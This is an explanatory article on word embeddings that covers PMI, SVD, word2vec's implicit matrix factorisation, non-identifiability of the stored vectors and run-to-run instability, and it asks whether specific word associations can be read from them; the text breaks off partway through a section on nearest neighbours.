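# Can low-rank factorisations of word co-occurrence data be interpreted for specific associations?

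## How word counts become a compressed table of associations

A word vector is a list of numbers, often a few hundred long, that represents a word in a computer. Words that people use in similar ways have similar vectors. To produce them, a program goes through a large collection of text (a corpus) and counts which words appear near which. It then compresses the resulting table, which is enormous and mostly empty, into one short list per word. One way to compress the table is singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra. Another way to get similar vectors is to train a small model such as word2vec, which Google researchers published in 2013 and which never builds the full table.

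Suppose someone has only the finished file, which lists a few hundred thousand words with 300 numbers for each. This file, without the corpus or the training procedure, is the stored matrix. Nurses work in hospitals, and text that mentions one often mentions the other. The owner of the file may want to know whether "nurse" and "hospital" are associated in it and, if so, which sentences in the corpus or which part of the training produced the link. The same questions arise for "nurse" and "women", where more is at stake because a program that uses the vectors to sort job applications, for example, might act on the link. Both are specific associations, meaning links between two named words or between a word and a named relation such as gender. What anyone can learn about them from the file depends on what the numbers are, which takes some arithmetic to explain.

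### Counting neighbours

The idea behind counting which words occur together goes back to the 1950s. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) traces it to linguists who noticed that synonyms such as "oculist" and "eye-doctor" tend to occur near the same words, including "eye" and "examined". This is the distributional hypothesis: words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. For example, a reader who has never met the word "ongchoi", but sees it beside garlic, rice and salty sauces, where spinach and chard also appear, will correctly guess that it is a leafy green.

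A co-occurrence matrix starts with a count of the words that appear near each word in a corpus, for example within four words on either side. Each row of the matrix is a word, each column is a context word, and each entry gives how often or how strongly the two appear together. In the part of a Wikipedia table that Jurafsky and Martin print, "cherry" appears near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice. The counts are 60 and 0 for "strawberry", and 5 and 1,670 for "digital". A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives a table with 50,000 columns, and most of the entries in any row are zero.

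Raw counts mostly follow how common the words are. "The" turns up near everything. The more useful quantity is how much more often two words meet than chance would bring them together, and the usual measure of that is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / ( P(w) × P(c) ) ]

Here P(w, c) is the share of all word-context pairs in the corpus that consist of w and c, P(w) is the share with w as the word, and P(c) is the share with c as the context. Suppose "nurse" makes up 0.1% of the words and "hospital" 0.2% of the contexts. If the two were independent, they would form 0.1% of 0.2% of the pairs, or 0.0002%. If they actually form 0.002%, the ratio is 10, and the PMI is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.30. The PMI is zero for words that occur together exactly as often as chance predicts and negative for words that occur together less often.

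In 1990 Church and Hanks, in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, brought this measure to the study of word association. Psychologists had until then collected associations by asking a few thousand people to write down the first word that came to mind, and "doctor" most often brought up "nurse". Church and Hanks wanted similar lists from text alone. In 15 million words of Associated Press news from 1987, "doctors" occurred 1,105 times and "hospitals" 676 times, and "hospitals" followed "doctors" within a five-word window 19 times. With logarithms to base 2, which they used, that gives a score of 8.6. For "doctors" and "nurses" the score was 10.7, on 30 meetings. "Doctor" and "with" scored 0.96. (All of these run a little high. A five-word window gives each pair four chances to meet, and dividing those out would take 2 off every score.)

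Church and Hanks also kept track of word order, which most later methods discard. In the following year's news, "doctors" came before "nurses" 99 times and after it 10 times, while "man" came before "woman" 256 times and after it 56 times. They saw biases "ranging from sexism to syntax" in such figures. Traces of gender were therefore visible in the counts long before anyone compressed them with a trained model.

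PMI is biased towards rare words. A misspelling that occurred only once in those 15 million words, right before "nurses" (which occurs 241 times), would score 15.9 by the same formula, far above "doctors". Church and Hanks therefore ignored any pair that occurred together five times or fewer. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, call this bias PMI's "Achilles' heel" and reduce it by treating rare contexts as somewhat more common than they are.

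Empty cells are the other problem. Most pairs of words never co-occur, so their PMI is the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. The common remedy is positive PMI, which puts a zero wherever PMI is negative or undefined. This discards any evidence that two words co-occur less often than chance predicts, though a modest corpus contains little such evidence anyway. Two words that each occur ten times per million should co-occur by chance about once in ten billion pairs, so never seeing them together in 15 million words doesn't show that they co-occur less often than chance.

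### Compressing the table

A table with four words and four contexts is small enough to compress by hand. A 1 stands for a strong association and a 0 for none.

| | hospital | patient | concert | melody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| nurse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| guitar | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| piano | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any table as a sum of layers. In each layer, every row and every column has a weight, and the layer as a whole has one number called its singular value. Each entry in the layer is the product of its row's weight, its column's weight and the singular value. Layers with larger singular values account for more of the table. Each layer corresponds to one component, an axis of the compressed space along which every word and every context has a position.

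The singular values of this table are 2, 1.618, 0.618 and 0. The layer with singular value 2 is musical. Guitar, piano, concert and melody each have a weight of 0.71 in it, so its entries where these words cross are 2 × 0.71 × 0.71 = 1, and its other entries are 0. The layer with singular value 1.618 is medical, with weights of 0.85 for doctor and hospital and 0.53 for nurse and patient. The layer with singular value 0.618 also involves only the medical words and corrects the main medical layer's errors. The fourth layer contributes nothing because guitar and piano have identical rows, which the musical layer already covers.

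A table's rank is the number of layers it needs, which is 3 here. Truncated SVD keeps only the d layers with the largest singular values. Eckart and Young proved in 1936 that no other table of rank d comes closer to the original in total squared error.

Keep two layers, then, and drop the one at 0.618. Two numbers per word and two per context are now enough to hold everything that remains. To find them, split each singular value evenly between the two sides, which means multiplying both the row weights and the column weights by its square root. With the medical component written first, the result is:

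- doctor and hospital: (1.08, 0)
- nurse and patient: (0.67, 0)
- guitar, piano, concert and melody: (0, 1)

The lists for the rows are word vectors and the lists for the columns are context vectors. To look up an entry of the table, take the dot product of the two: multiply the first numbers together, multiply the second numbers together, and add. Guitar and concert give 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, as they should. Doctor and concert give 0, also right. Doctor and hospital give 1.08 × 1.08 = 1.17, where the original had 1. Doing this for all sixteen pairs rebuilds the whole table:

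| | hospital | patient | concert | melody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | 1.17 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| nurse | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| guitar | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| piano | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The squared errors add up to 0.38, the square of the discarded singular value. The compressed table reproduces the musical half exactly and the medical half approximately, although nurse and patient, which had no association in the original, now have one of 0.45.

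Text researchers took up the method around 1990 to improve search engines. A search for "look-up" misses a document that uses only "retrieval", and Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990) tried to fix this in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*. The columns of their table were documents instead of context words, but the algebra is the same. They demonstrated the method on the titles of nine technical memos, five about how people use computers and four about graph theory. When they kept two components and searched for "human computer interaction", all five relevant titles were close to the query, including two that shared no indexed word with it.

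Whether a given word appears in a given document is partly luck. If 95 of the 100 documents that contain "access" also contain "retrieval", the absence of "retrieval" from the other five may be an accident of phrasing, and a good method should fill the gap. Deerwester and colleagues therefore did not want the compressed table to reproduce the original exactly. They used 50 to 100 components and chose the number by how well the search worked. They treated the components only as tools for search, writing, "We make no attempt to interpret the underlying factors". *A Solution to Plato's Problem* (Landauer and Dumais, 1997) went further and proposed the method as a theory of how people learn what words mean. In its simulation, the method picked up English vocabulary from text at a rate comparable to that of schoolchildren.

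### word2vec and its implicit table

word2vec gets to its vectors by a different road. It comes in several versions, and the one that matters here is the skip-gram version with negative sampling, which Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, introduced. The name word2vec always means that version below.

Each word starts with two vectors of random numbers, one for its use as a word and one for its use as a context. As the program moves through the corpus, it takes each real pair, such as "nurse" with "hospital" in its window, and makes k false pairs by replacing "hospital" with randomly drawn words. For each pair, it computes the dot product x of the word vector and the context vector. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which is near 1 for large positive x and near 0 for large negative x, turns x into the estimated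 probability that the pair is real. The program then adjusts the vectors slightly to raise this probability for the real pair and lower it for the false ones. Over the whole corpus, these adjustments reduce the training objective, which is the total penalty for giving real pairs low probabilities and false pairs high ones. Mikolov and colleagues found that values of k from 5 to 20 work well on small corpora and that 2 to 5 can be enough on large ones.

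Readers at the time had trouble with the equations. Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, called the original description "somewhat cryptic" and worked through it line by line. They explain that each word needs two vectors because words rarely appear in their own context. The dot product of "dog" the word with "dog" the context ought to be low, but it could not be if both used the same vector, since the dot product of a vector with itself is never negative. They also explain that training needs false pairs to rule out a trivial solution. Without them, the model could give all words and contexts the same vector, long enough for every dot product to reach about 40, and rate every pair as real with a probability of practically 1.

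On the larger puzzle, why any of this yields good word vectors, the note was frank: "Good question. We don't really know."

Later the same year the two had part of an answer. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, asked what values the dot products would take if training succeeded completely. The argument is short. Fix one word w and one context c. Suppose that the pair occurs a times for real in the corpus and that the random draws produce it b times. The penalty for this pair is smallest when the model's guess matches the actual proportion, a/(a + b), and σ(x) equals a/(a + b) exactly when x = log(a/b). The number of random draws follows from how common the two words are and from k: b is k times the number of meetings that chance alone would produce. So a/b is the ratio inside the PMI formula, divided by k, and

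word vector · context vector = PMI(w, c) − log k

This is the equation for a factorised table. word2vec, which nobody had designed as a matrix method, implicitly factorises a PMI matrix in which every entry is lower by the logarithm of the number of negative samples. In the "nurse" and "hospital" example with a PMI of 2.30, five false pairs per real one would put the ideal dot product at 2.30 − 1.61 = 0.69. With one false pair the shift vanishes and the target is PMI itself. (The actual software draws its false contexts with a slight preference for rare words. That changes the P(c) in the PMI formula a little and leaves the argument standing.)

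The result holds exactly only if nothing limits the rank. The argument assumes that training can set each dot product independently, which isn't possible with 300 numbers per word. Any change to the vector for "nurse" that corrects its dot product with "hospital" also shifts its dot products with nearly every other context. Levy and Goldberg trained on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 189,533 words, which makes a table of about 36 billion entries. At 1,000 dimensions, the two sets of vectors contain about 380 million numbers. With k set to 1, the trained model missed the best possible value of the objective by 31.4% at 100 dimensions and by 7.4% at 1,000. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) state in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* that exact recovery needs at least as many dimensions as the rank of the PMI matrix, and that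 in practice there are never that many. Word2vec therefore stores some low-rank approximation to the shifted table, and the 2014 result does not determine which one.

Word2vec's factorisation differs from the one truncated SVD would give, because SVD treats errors in all entries alike, whereas word2vec gives more weight to errors on pairs that occur often (Salle, Idiart and Villavicencio, 2016, *Matrix Factorization using Window Sampling and Negative Sampling for Improved Word Representations*). GloVe, another popular method, also gives more weight to frequent pairs, and fits its vectors to the logarithms of the counts. *A comparison of correspondence analysis with PMI-based word embedding methods* (Qi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2024) classes all three methods as related to PMI factorisation, since GloVe also comes close to factorising a PMI matrix with a constant shift. When Levy and colleagues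 gave the methods the same window settings, the same smoothing and the same chance to tune, most of the newer methods' apparent advantage disappeared, and no method was consistently best. Much of what one learns about reading an SVD table therefore has a fair chance of applying to word2vec, though the difference in weighting is a reason to check each time.

### Closeness and analogy

Two words can be close in two senses, and the question about "nurse" and "hospital" comes out differently depending on which one is meant.

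Words have a first-order association when they appear near each other. In the compressed table, this association is the dot product of a word vector and a context vector, which approximates PMI. Words have second-order similarity when they appear near the same other words, even if they never appear near each other, and it is measured by comparing their word vectors. In the small table, guitar and piano have perfect second-order similarity because their rows are identical, but the table doesn't record whether they ever occur in the same sentence.

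The division loosely matches Jurafsky and Martin's distinction between related words and similar words. Coffee and a cup share almost no features, but they are related because they belong to the same everyday event. "Nurse", "scalpel" and "hospital" are related as parts of one setting. "Nurse" and "doctor" are also similar, because either could fill the same slot in many sentences.

The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

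cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (length of x × length of y)

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It ignores length, so a common word and a rare one can still match. On the five informative columns of the Wikipedia table (computer, data, result, pie, sugar), the cosine between "cherry" and "strawberry" is 0.97, although "cherry" appears near "pie" seven times as often. The cosine between "cherry" and "digital" is 0.02. In the small medical table, "doctor" and "nurse" have a cosine of 0.71 before compression. After compression, both lie on the same axis and their cosine is 1.

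The two kinds of closeness also call for different scalings, as Deerwester and colleagues had already noticed. Splitting the singular values evenly is right for rebuilding an entry. To compare two words, one should instead multiply the row weights by the full singular value, which moves doctor to (1.38, 0) and nurse to (0.85, 0). Their dot product is then 1.17, the same as for their rows in the rebuilt table, whereas the even split gives 0.72. In practice, people still use the even split to compare words. Levy and Goldberg recommend it and admit that the theory gives no clear reason for it, but it does much better on tests of word meaning.

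There is a more practical catch. Most users keep the word vectors and ignore the context vectors, and many files contain only the word vectors. Someone who opens such a file and computes the cosine between "nurse" and "hospital" has therefore measured whether the two words keep similar company, which is a different matter from whether they appear together. Other files, GloVe's among them, may hold the sum of the two vectors for each word. Levy and colleagues multiplied out what happens then. For words x and y with word vectors w and context vectors c, the dot product of the sums is

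w_x · w_y + c_x · c_y + w_x · c_y + c_x · w_y

The first two terms are second-order and the last two are first-order, so a cosine from such a file blends both. A cosine cannot be interpreted precisely without knowing which vectors the file contains.

The standard way to look for a named relation, such as the one between a country and its capital, is arithmetic on the vectors, since a single cosine is not enough. For example, one subtracts the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid", adds the vector for "France", and looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. In the vectors of Mikolov and colleagues, that word is "Paris". The idea is that "Madrid" minus "Spain" leaves a direction that means something like "capital of", which can be added to other countries. In the most famous example, which concerns gender, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector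 near "queen". If that works, "woman" minus "man" might serve as a direction for gender, and one could measure how far along it "nurse" lies.

Mikolov and colleagues tested their models on a long list of such puzzles, some about facts and some about grammar ("quick" is to "quickly" as "slow" is to what?). A 300-dimensional model, trained on a billion words of news with 15 false pairs per real one, answered 61% correctly. The search excludes the three words in the sum, so "France" could not be the answer even if it were the nearest word. As Karkada and colleagues point out, the training objective does not include analogies. The pattern emerges from training the model only to tell real pairs from random ones.

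### Three views of the stored matrix

People disagree about how much one can learn from the stored matrix. Some regard it as opaque, because a single number in it means nothing by itself and compression spreads each association across many numbers. Others think that one can read specific associations from it with the right method, whether that is a dot product, a direction or a better choice of axes. Still others look for the explanation in the corpus that supplied the counts and the training objective that turned them into vectors, rather than in the matrix.

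## The view that the stored matrix is opaque

In a table of raw counts, every column has a label, so the 442 in the row for "cherry" and the column for "pie" records how often the two words occurred together. Compression removes these labels, and someone who looks up "nurse" in a 300-dimensional file finds 300 numbers with no stated meaning. According to the view that the matrix is opaque, the individual numbers have no meaning, and even the angles between the vectors are partly accidental. A second training run on the same text would also have produced a different file.

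### Axes without labels

Deerwester and colleagues, who brought SVD to text search, could have tried to label their factors. They described their method in terms of factor analysis, which psychologists use to explain many test scores by a few underlying abilities. Psychologists often turn the axes after such an analysis until each one lines up with a group of related tests, and then name it. Deerwester and colleagues declined to "rotate" their factors. They wanted to represent words and documents without the ambiguity of single words, and a search engine needs only the distances between these representations. They also suspected that different parts of the space would serve different parts of the language, in which case one axis could separate medical words by one property and legal words by another. They didn't look for meaning in the factors because search worked without it, so this doesn't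 show that the factors lack meaning.

In *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017) trained 300-dimensional GloVe vectors on English Wikipedia and sorted more than 6,500 words into 110 categories, such as sciences, cars and cooking. For each category, they measured how much its words differ from the rest of the vocabulary on each of the 300 coordinates. A few coordinates were fairly specific, such as the second, which mostly picks out the sciences. The 45th picks out housing, rooms and sciences together, and the sixth is weakly related to a great many categories. Mathematical words stand out on only a few coordinates, while animals and tools are spread over many. A second training run from a different random start gave similar results, except that the coordinates were in a different order.

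They also scored each coordinate. For a category of n words, they took the 5n words with the highest values on the coordinate and the 5n with the lowest, and checked what share of the category turned up at one end. A coordinate's score is the share for its best category. GloVe's coordinates averaged 12.0%, against 5.1% for coordinates filled with random numbers. A typical coordinate therefore has some meaning, but hardly enough to name it. (The categories are in the vectors all the same, since suitable combinations of coordinates bring them out.)

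We should expect this because the training objectives of GloVe and word2vec depend on the word and context vectors only through their dot products, which don't change when all the vectors are rotated together. When the four-word table is compressed to two numbers per word, the first number is medical and the second is musical. Rotating all the vectors by 45 degrees moves doctor from (1.08, 0) to (0.77, 0.77) and guitar from (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71). Each coordinate now mixes medicine and music, but the dot product of doctor and hospital is still 1.17, and that of doctor and concert is still 0, so both arrangements fit equally well. With 300 axes there are infinitely many possible rotations, and almost all of them spread a category over many coordinates.

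Rotation scrambles the coordinates of the word vectors but preserves every length and angle, so all dot products and cosines stay the same. Anyone who wants to know how "nurse" and "hospital" are associated can use these values and ignore the coordinates.

Plain SVD doesn't have this freedom. As Deerwester and colleagues note, the decomposition is unique apart from the order and signs of its components. This holds as long as the singular values differ. In the small table they are 2 and 1.618, so the medical and musical axes are the only correct answer. If nurse were also associated with patient, the medical half of the table would look exactly like the musical half, both singular values would be 2, and the rotated axes would be just as correct. Exact ties are rare in large tables, but near-ties are common, and a small change in the counts can then turn the axes a long way. Even a unique axis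 doesn't have to mean anything, because SVD puts its axes at right angles and orders them by how much of the table they account for, and topics need not follow either rule.

### Stretches and shears

Rotation is the mildest of the changes that the data permit. Let C be any invertible matrix, which means that some other matrix undoes its effect. Multiply every word vector w by C and every context vector c by the inverse transpose of C, and the two changes cancel in every dot product:

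(C w) · (C⁻ᵀ c) = w · c

The reconstructed scores stay the same, so many different sets of vectors fit the data equally well, and collecting any amount of further data would not narrow these to a single set. This is called non-identifiability.

Many choices of C change the angles. For example, the shear C = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] adds each word vector's second number to its first. The matching change to the context vectors subtracts each context vector's first number from its second.

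| | Original | Rotated by 45° | Sheared |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor (word) | (1.08, 0) | (0.77, 0.77) | (1.08, 0) |
| guitar (word) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (1, 1) |
| hospital (context) | (1.08, 0) | (0.77, 0.77) | (1.08, −1.08) |
| concert (context) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |
| score of doctor with hospital | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| score of guitar with hospital | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cosine of doctor and guitar | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

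Doctor and guitar share no contexts, but after the shear their cosine is 0.71, the same as that of doctor and nurse in the uncompressed table. A stronger shear would bring the cosine of doctor and guitar arbitrarily close to 1, and a shear in the opposite direction would make it negative. None of these shears changes the word-context scores.

Some properties of the word vectors stay the same for any C. The vectors for "doctor" and "nurse" lie on one line through the origin, and they still share such a line after C is applied. If "Madrid" minus "Spain" exactly equalled "Paris" minus "France", that equality would also hold. In real vectors the two differences match only approximately, however, and the search for the nearest word uses cosines, which C can change.

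Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, counted the dimensions along which C can change the cosines without changing the fit. With d numbers per word, C has d² free entries. Rotations account for d(d − 1)/2 of these degrees of freedom and a change of overall scale for one more, and neither affects cosines. That leaves d(d + 1)/2 − 1 dimensions, which is two when d = 2 (a shear and a stretch of one axis relative to the other) and 45,149 when d = 300. The argument covers latent semantic analysis, word2vec and GloVe, because in all three the objective depends only on the product of the two sets of vectors.

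Users of SVD divide the singular values between the word vectors and the context vectors, and researchers have tuned the exponent that controls this split on tests of word meaning. Carrington and colleagues point out that every exponent gives the same fit, so tuning it searches a single curve within an enormous set of solutions for the highest test score. They could see no clear reason for choosing that curve. On WordSim-353, a list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity, they did about as well when they replaced the singular values in this role with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and then with random numbers.

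To preserve second-order similarity as it appears in the compressed table, the exponent has to be 1, which gives the word vectors the full singular values. Apart from rotations of those vectors, no other choice gives the same dot products, regardless of which exponent scores best on tests.

Carrington and colleagues also stretched the 300 axes of pretrained vectors to raise the test scores directly. For word2vec, the rank correlation between cosines and human ratings rose from 0.70 to 0.80 on WordSim-353 and from 0.44 to 0.58 on SimLex-999. Much of the WordSim-353 gain may be overfitting, because they adjusted 300 numbers to fit only 353 word pairs, and they warn that serious use would require checking the result on new pairs. The stretched vectors, with matching context vectors, still fit the corpus exactly as well as the originals.

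The original GloVe vectors scored near the top of the range when compared with batches of a thousand random changes to their axes. If training set C at random, they should have scored somewhere in the middle, so the choice of C does not seem entirely arbitrary.

Extra conditions can restore uniqueness. Each coordinate can be treated as a vector with one entry per word in the vocabulary. Carrington and colleagues prove that if these vectors must have length 1 and be at right angles to each other, the solutions differ only by rotation and all cosines are fixed. Only one solution remains if the context coordinates must also be at right angles, have different lengths in descending order, and each begin with a positive number. This is SVD with all the singular values on the context side. Uniqueness doesn't guarantee better results, though. When the researchers imposed the first condition on existing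 word vectors, GloVe's correlation on WordSim-353 rose from 0.601 to 0.641, while word2vec's fell from 0.700 to 0.645.

### Which objectives settle the angles

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) describes the same problem in recommendation systems, where the rows of the table are users and the columns are items such as films. It studies changes that only stretch or shrink the axes. Suppose the small table had a fifth word, "therapist", that occurred in both medical and musical contexts and had the vector (1, 1). Its cosine would be 0.71 with both doctor and guitar. Tripling every word's medical number and dividing every context's medical number by three would leave the scores unchanged, but it would move therapist to (3, 1), where its cosine is 0.95 with doctor and 0.32 with guitar.

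The type of regularisation, a penalty on large numbers that keeps a model from fitting noise, determines whether training allows such a stretch. Steck and colleagues compare two common kinds. The first penalises the rebuilt scores, which a stretch doesn't change, so the cosines remain arbitrary. The second penalises the two sets of vectors separately, which fixes the cosines because most changes to the vectors increase their total length. In the four-word table, the squares of all the numbers add up to 7.2 in the original version and 10.9 after the shear, so this penalty rules out the shear. A rotation is still possible because it leaves the total at 7.2.

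With the first penalty and no limit on the rank, one permissible rescaling of the axes gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly zero, which Steck and colleagues call "quite a bizarre result". Another makes the cosines between users equal to those in the raw data, as if there had been no training. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters and trained 50-dimensional vectors with this penalty. Three reasonable ways to scale the axes gave very different similarities between items.

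The second penalty happens to split the singular values evenly between the two sides, which lends some support to practitioners' preference for an even split. Steck and colleagues leave open whether this penalty produces the best cosines. The standard word2vec objective includes neither penalty, so in theory it leaves the cosines undetermined.

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts this result but thinks the explanation given for it is wrong. If training holds the item vectors at length 1, the freedom never arises, because a stretch would change their lengths. Dividing each vector by its length after training does not help, because the stretch has already changed the directions. Bouhsine's proof covers only stretches along the axes. *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026) proves more generally that if all vectors in both sets have length 1 and each set spreads out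 enough to fill the space, the only remaining freedom is rotation. Neither result applies to an ordinary word2vec file, because word2vec doesn't fix the lengths during training, and Bouhsine concedes that cosines from such models are suspect.

Another solution requires no new training. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) recommends that analysts rely on quantities that no invertible C can alter. One such quantity is the table rebuilt by multiplying the two sets of vectors back together, and Steck and colleagues suggest comparing its whole rows. In the sheared version of the example, doctor's row is still (1.17, 0.72, 0, 0) and guitar's is still (0, 0, 1, 1), so their cosine is 0, as it should be.

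This requires the context vectors, which many files leave out. The objection holds for those files, because their owner cannot tell from the word vectors alone which C the training settled on or whether it was a sensible one.

Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, needed a unique solution for a different reason, which was to measure how uncertain word vectors are. They used a version of word2vec that gives a probability distribution over possible vectors instead of a single best fit. Non-identifiability makes even the average of that distribution useless, because any set of vectors is as probable as the same set with all signs reversed, so every vector averages to zero. They prove that the fit leaves K × K degrees of freedom when each word has K numbers, and note that penalising the vectors' lengths still allows rotations.

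They solve this by fixing K of the context vectors in advance, at any values that form an invertible matrix. They prove that the restricted model can still produce any set of scores that the unrestricted one could, and that only one set of vectors now produces each set of scores. In the small table, if hospital is fixed at (1, 0) and concert at (0, 1), doctor has to be (1.17, 0), nurse (0.72, 0) and guitar (0, 1). Each coordinate can be labelled again, because it is now the word's score with one of the two fixed contexts. However, the choice of fixed contexts is only a convention, and other choices would give different cosines but the same scores.

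### Training the same model twice

If word2vec's objective leaves the cosines open, one might expect separate training runs to disagree wildly about them. Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, a master's thesis at Heidelberg, trained the model 128 times on shuffled copies of the English Wikipedia. Each run came out in a different random orientation. But the cosine of "cat" and "dog" was 0.6805 in the first run, 0.6840 in the second, 0.6782 in the third and 0.6837 in the last. Stretches and shears could have put it almost anywhere. Evidently the training procedure arrives at nearly the same C each time, up to rotation, although the objective does not require it to. (Models that use one set of vectors for both words and contexts have only the rotations to begin with.)

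Results from small corpora are less reassuring. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, trained word2vec three times on about 28,000 sentences from the arts pages of the *New York Times*, in which "international" occurs 106 times. They listed the ten words closest to "international" in each run. Any two lists shared four words on average, and only "metropolitan" and "national" appeared in all three. The list included "debut" and "folk" in one run and "whitney" and "bard" in another. In a different corpus, they found that rare words usually kept few of the same neighbours from run to run and common words kept more, while the number kept varied greatly among words of medium frequency.

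To find out why, they fitted a statistical model to the stability of 2,521 words across several corpora and methods. The place where a word first appears in the training text had the largest weights, but it can't matter much, because the model explained 30.1% of the variation with this information and 29.1% without it.

Lists of neighbours also make the changes look bigger than they are. In two of Rettenmeier's Wikipedia runs, "momentum" kept eight of its ten nearest words. One of the two it lost, "angular", fell from ninth place to eleventh when its cosine slipped from 0.576 to 0.570. Rettenmeier then calculated how often a word's nearest neighbour would stay the same if the cosines of all pairs of words fluctuated by the same amount, so that words differed only in how close the cosines of their top neighbours were. Across seven languages and three methods, this calculation correlated with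 the measured stability at about 0.97 or higher. An unstable list therefore mostly means that many words are nearly tied. This helps with interpreting a specific association, because the cosine between two named words can be much steadier than its rank.

Some training runs produce better models than others. Rettenmeier also trained fastText, an extension of word2vec that uses parts of words, 128 times per language and tested each model on the standard analogy puzzles. Scores ranged only from 73.7% to 74.8% in English, but from 38.6% to 47.4% in Finnish. Someone who tests a named relation on a single Finnish file could therefore be badly misled by chance variation between runs.

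The randomness has several sources. *Analyzing Hypersensitive AI* (2018) reports that Google's word2vec program starts its random number generators from fixed seeds, so the random starting vectors are the same every time. Much of the variation comes from training on several processor threads at once, which update the same vectors in an unpredictable order. SVD on a table of positive PMI has no random component, as Wendlandt and colleagues point out, so the same corpus and settings always give the same vectors. Rettenmeier warns that this consistency creates "a false sense of reliability", because any compression distorts the data somewhat and a method without randomness repeats the same distortion every time.

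### Whether the format is to blame

The difficulties so far have come from the format, a product of two matrices with unlabelled axes. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people blame the format too much. It discusses the far larger neural networks behind systems such as GPT-4, which critics called "giant inscrutable matrices" and hoped to replace with something easier to understand. The essay claims that any model that predicted human text equally well would be about as hard to interpret, because it would have to represent everything people write about, which includes everything that exists and much that doesn't. The essay offers no test of this prediction beyond asking readers whether they can imagine a simpler model doing as well.

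Word counts allow a partial test, because one can remove the compression and see what difficulty remains. Levy and Goldberg's uncompressed Wikipedia table has about 36 billion cells, each with a plain meaning. The essay is right to the extent that nobody could learn how nurses are described in the corpus by reading all 189,533 entries in one row. But the association between one named pair of words can be read from a single cell, however complicated the rest of the language may be.

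The format also adds difficulties, even when the subject matter is as simple as that of the four-word table. There, a 45-degree rotation made both coordinates unreadable, and a shear made the vector for "doctor" resemble the one for "guitar". In both cases, multiplying the word vectors by the context vectors recovers the labelled cells, along with any compression errors.

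## The view that associations can be read from the stored matrix

People who think the matrix is readable claim that some calculations give the same answer however training happened to rotate the axes, and that a good rule can find axes people can name. They do not claim that every number in the matrix has a meaning. The methods differ in what they reveal about a pair of words such as "nurse" and "hospital", and in how much of the trained model they need.

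### Scores of named pairs

The most direct way to read an association is to take the dot product of a word vector and a context vector, such as those for "nurse" and "hospital" respectively. Rotating, stretching or shearing the axes does not change this value. In a word2vec file, adding log k to it gives an estimate of the pair's PMI.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, used such scores to inspect word2vec. Anyone who has kept the context vectors can compute a word's dot product with every context and list the highest scores, although Levy and Goldberg agreed that nobody can give a meaning to a single coordinate. Each of their contexts consisted of another word plus its grammatical link to the target. They trained 300-dimensional vectors on Wikipedia. For "hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books, the top five contexts all came from phrases in which people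 study, learn or stay at a place. For "turing", the top contexts included "machine", "test" and "theorem", and for "florida" they included "marlins", "beach" and "tampa". A reader who knows the subject will recognise these specific associations.

A dot product is a sum with one term per component, so a score can also be split into each component's contribution. In the four-word table, doctor and hospital score 1.17, all of it from the medical axis. Rotating the axes changes the terms but not their total. After the 45-degree rotation, each axis contributes 0.585 to the same score. Guitar and hospital still score 0, but now as the sum of −0.54 and 0.54, which looks like two strong effects cancelling. Splitting a score is therefore useful only once somebody has found good axes.

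Reading associations this way also requires the context vectors. The word2vec program discards them by default when training ends, as *A Dual Embedding Space Model for Document Ranking* (2016) notes, so Levy and Goldberg had to modify it to get them.

### Nearest neighbours

The word vectors alone are enough to list the words with the highest cosines to a given word. This list shows which words occur in similar contexts. *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding* (Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell, 2012) lists the neighbours of "pear" in an SVD model as mango, plum, cranberry, blueberry and melon. A reader can tell from this, without understanding the coordinates, that the model places pears among fruit.

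What counts as similar company depends on how the builder defined a context. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on the same Wikipedia text with ordinary five-word windows and with grammatical contexts:

| | Five-word window | Grammatical contexts |
|---|---|---|
| hogwarts | dumbledore, hallows, half-blood, malfoy, snape | sunnydale, collinwood, calarts, greendale, millfield |
| florida | gainesville, fla, jacksonville, tampa, lauderdale | texas, louisiana, georgia, california, carolina |

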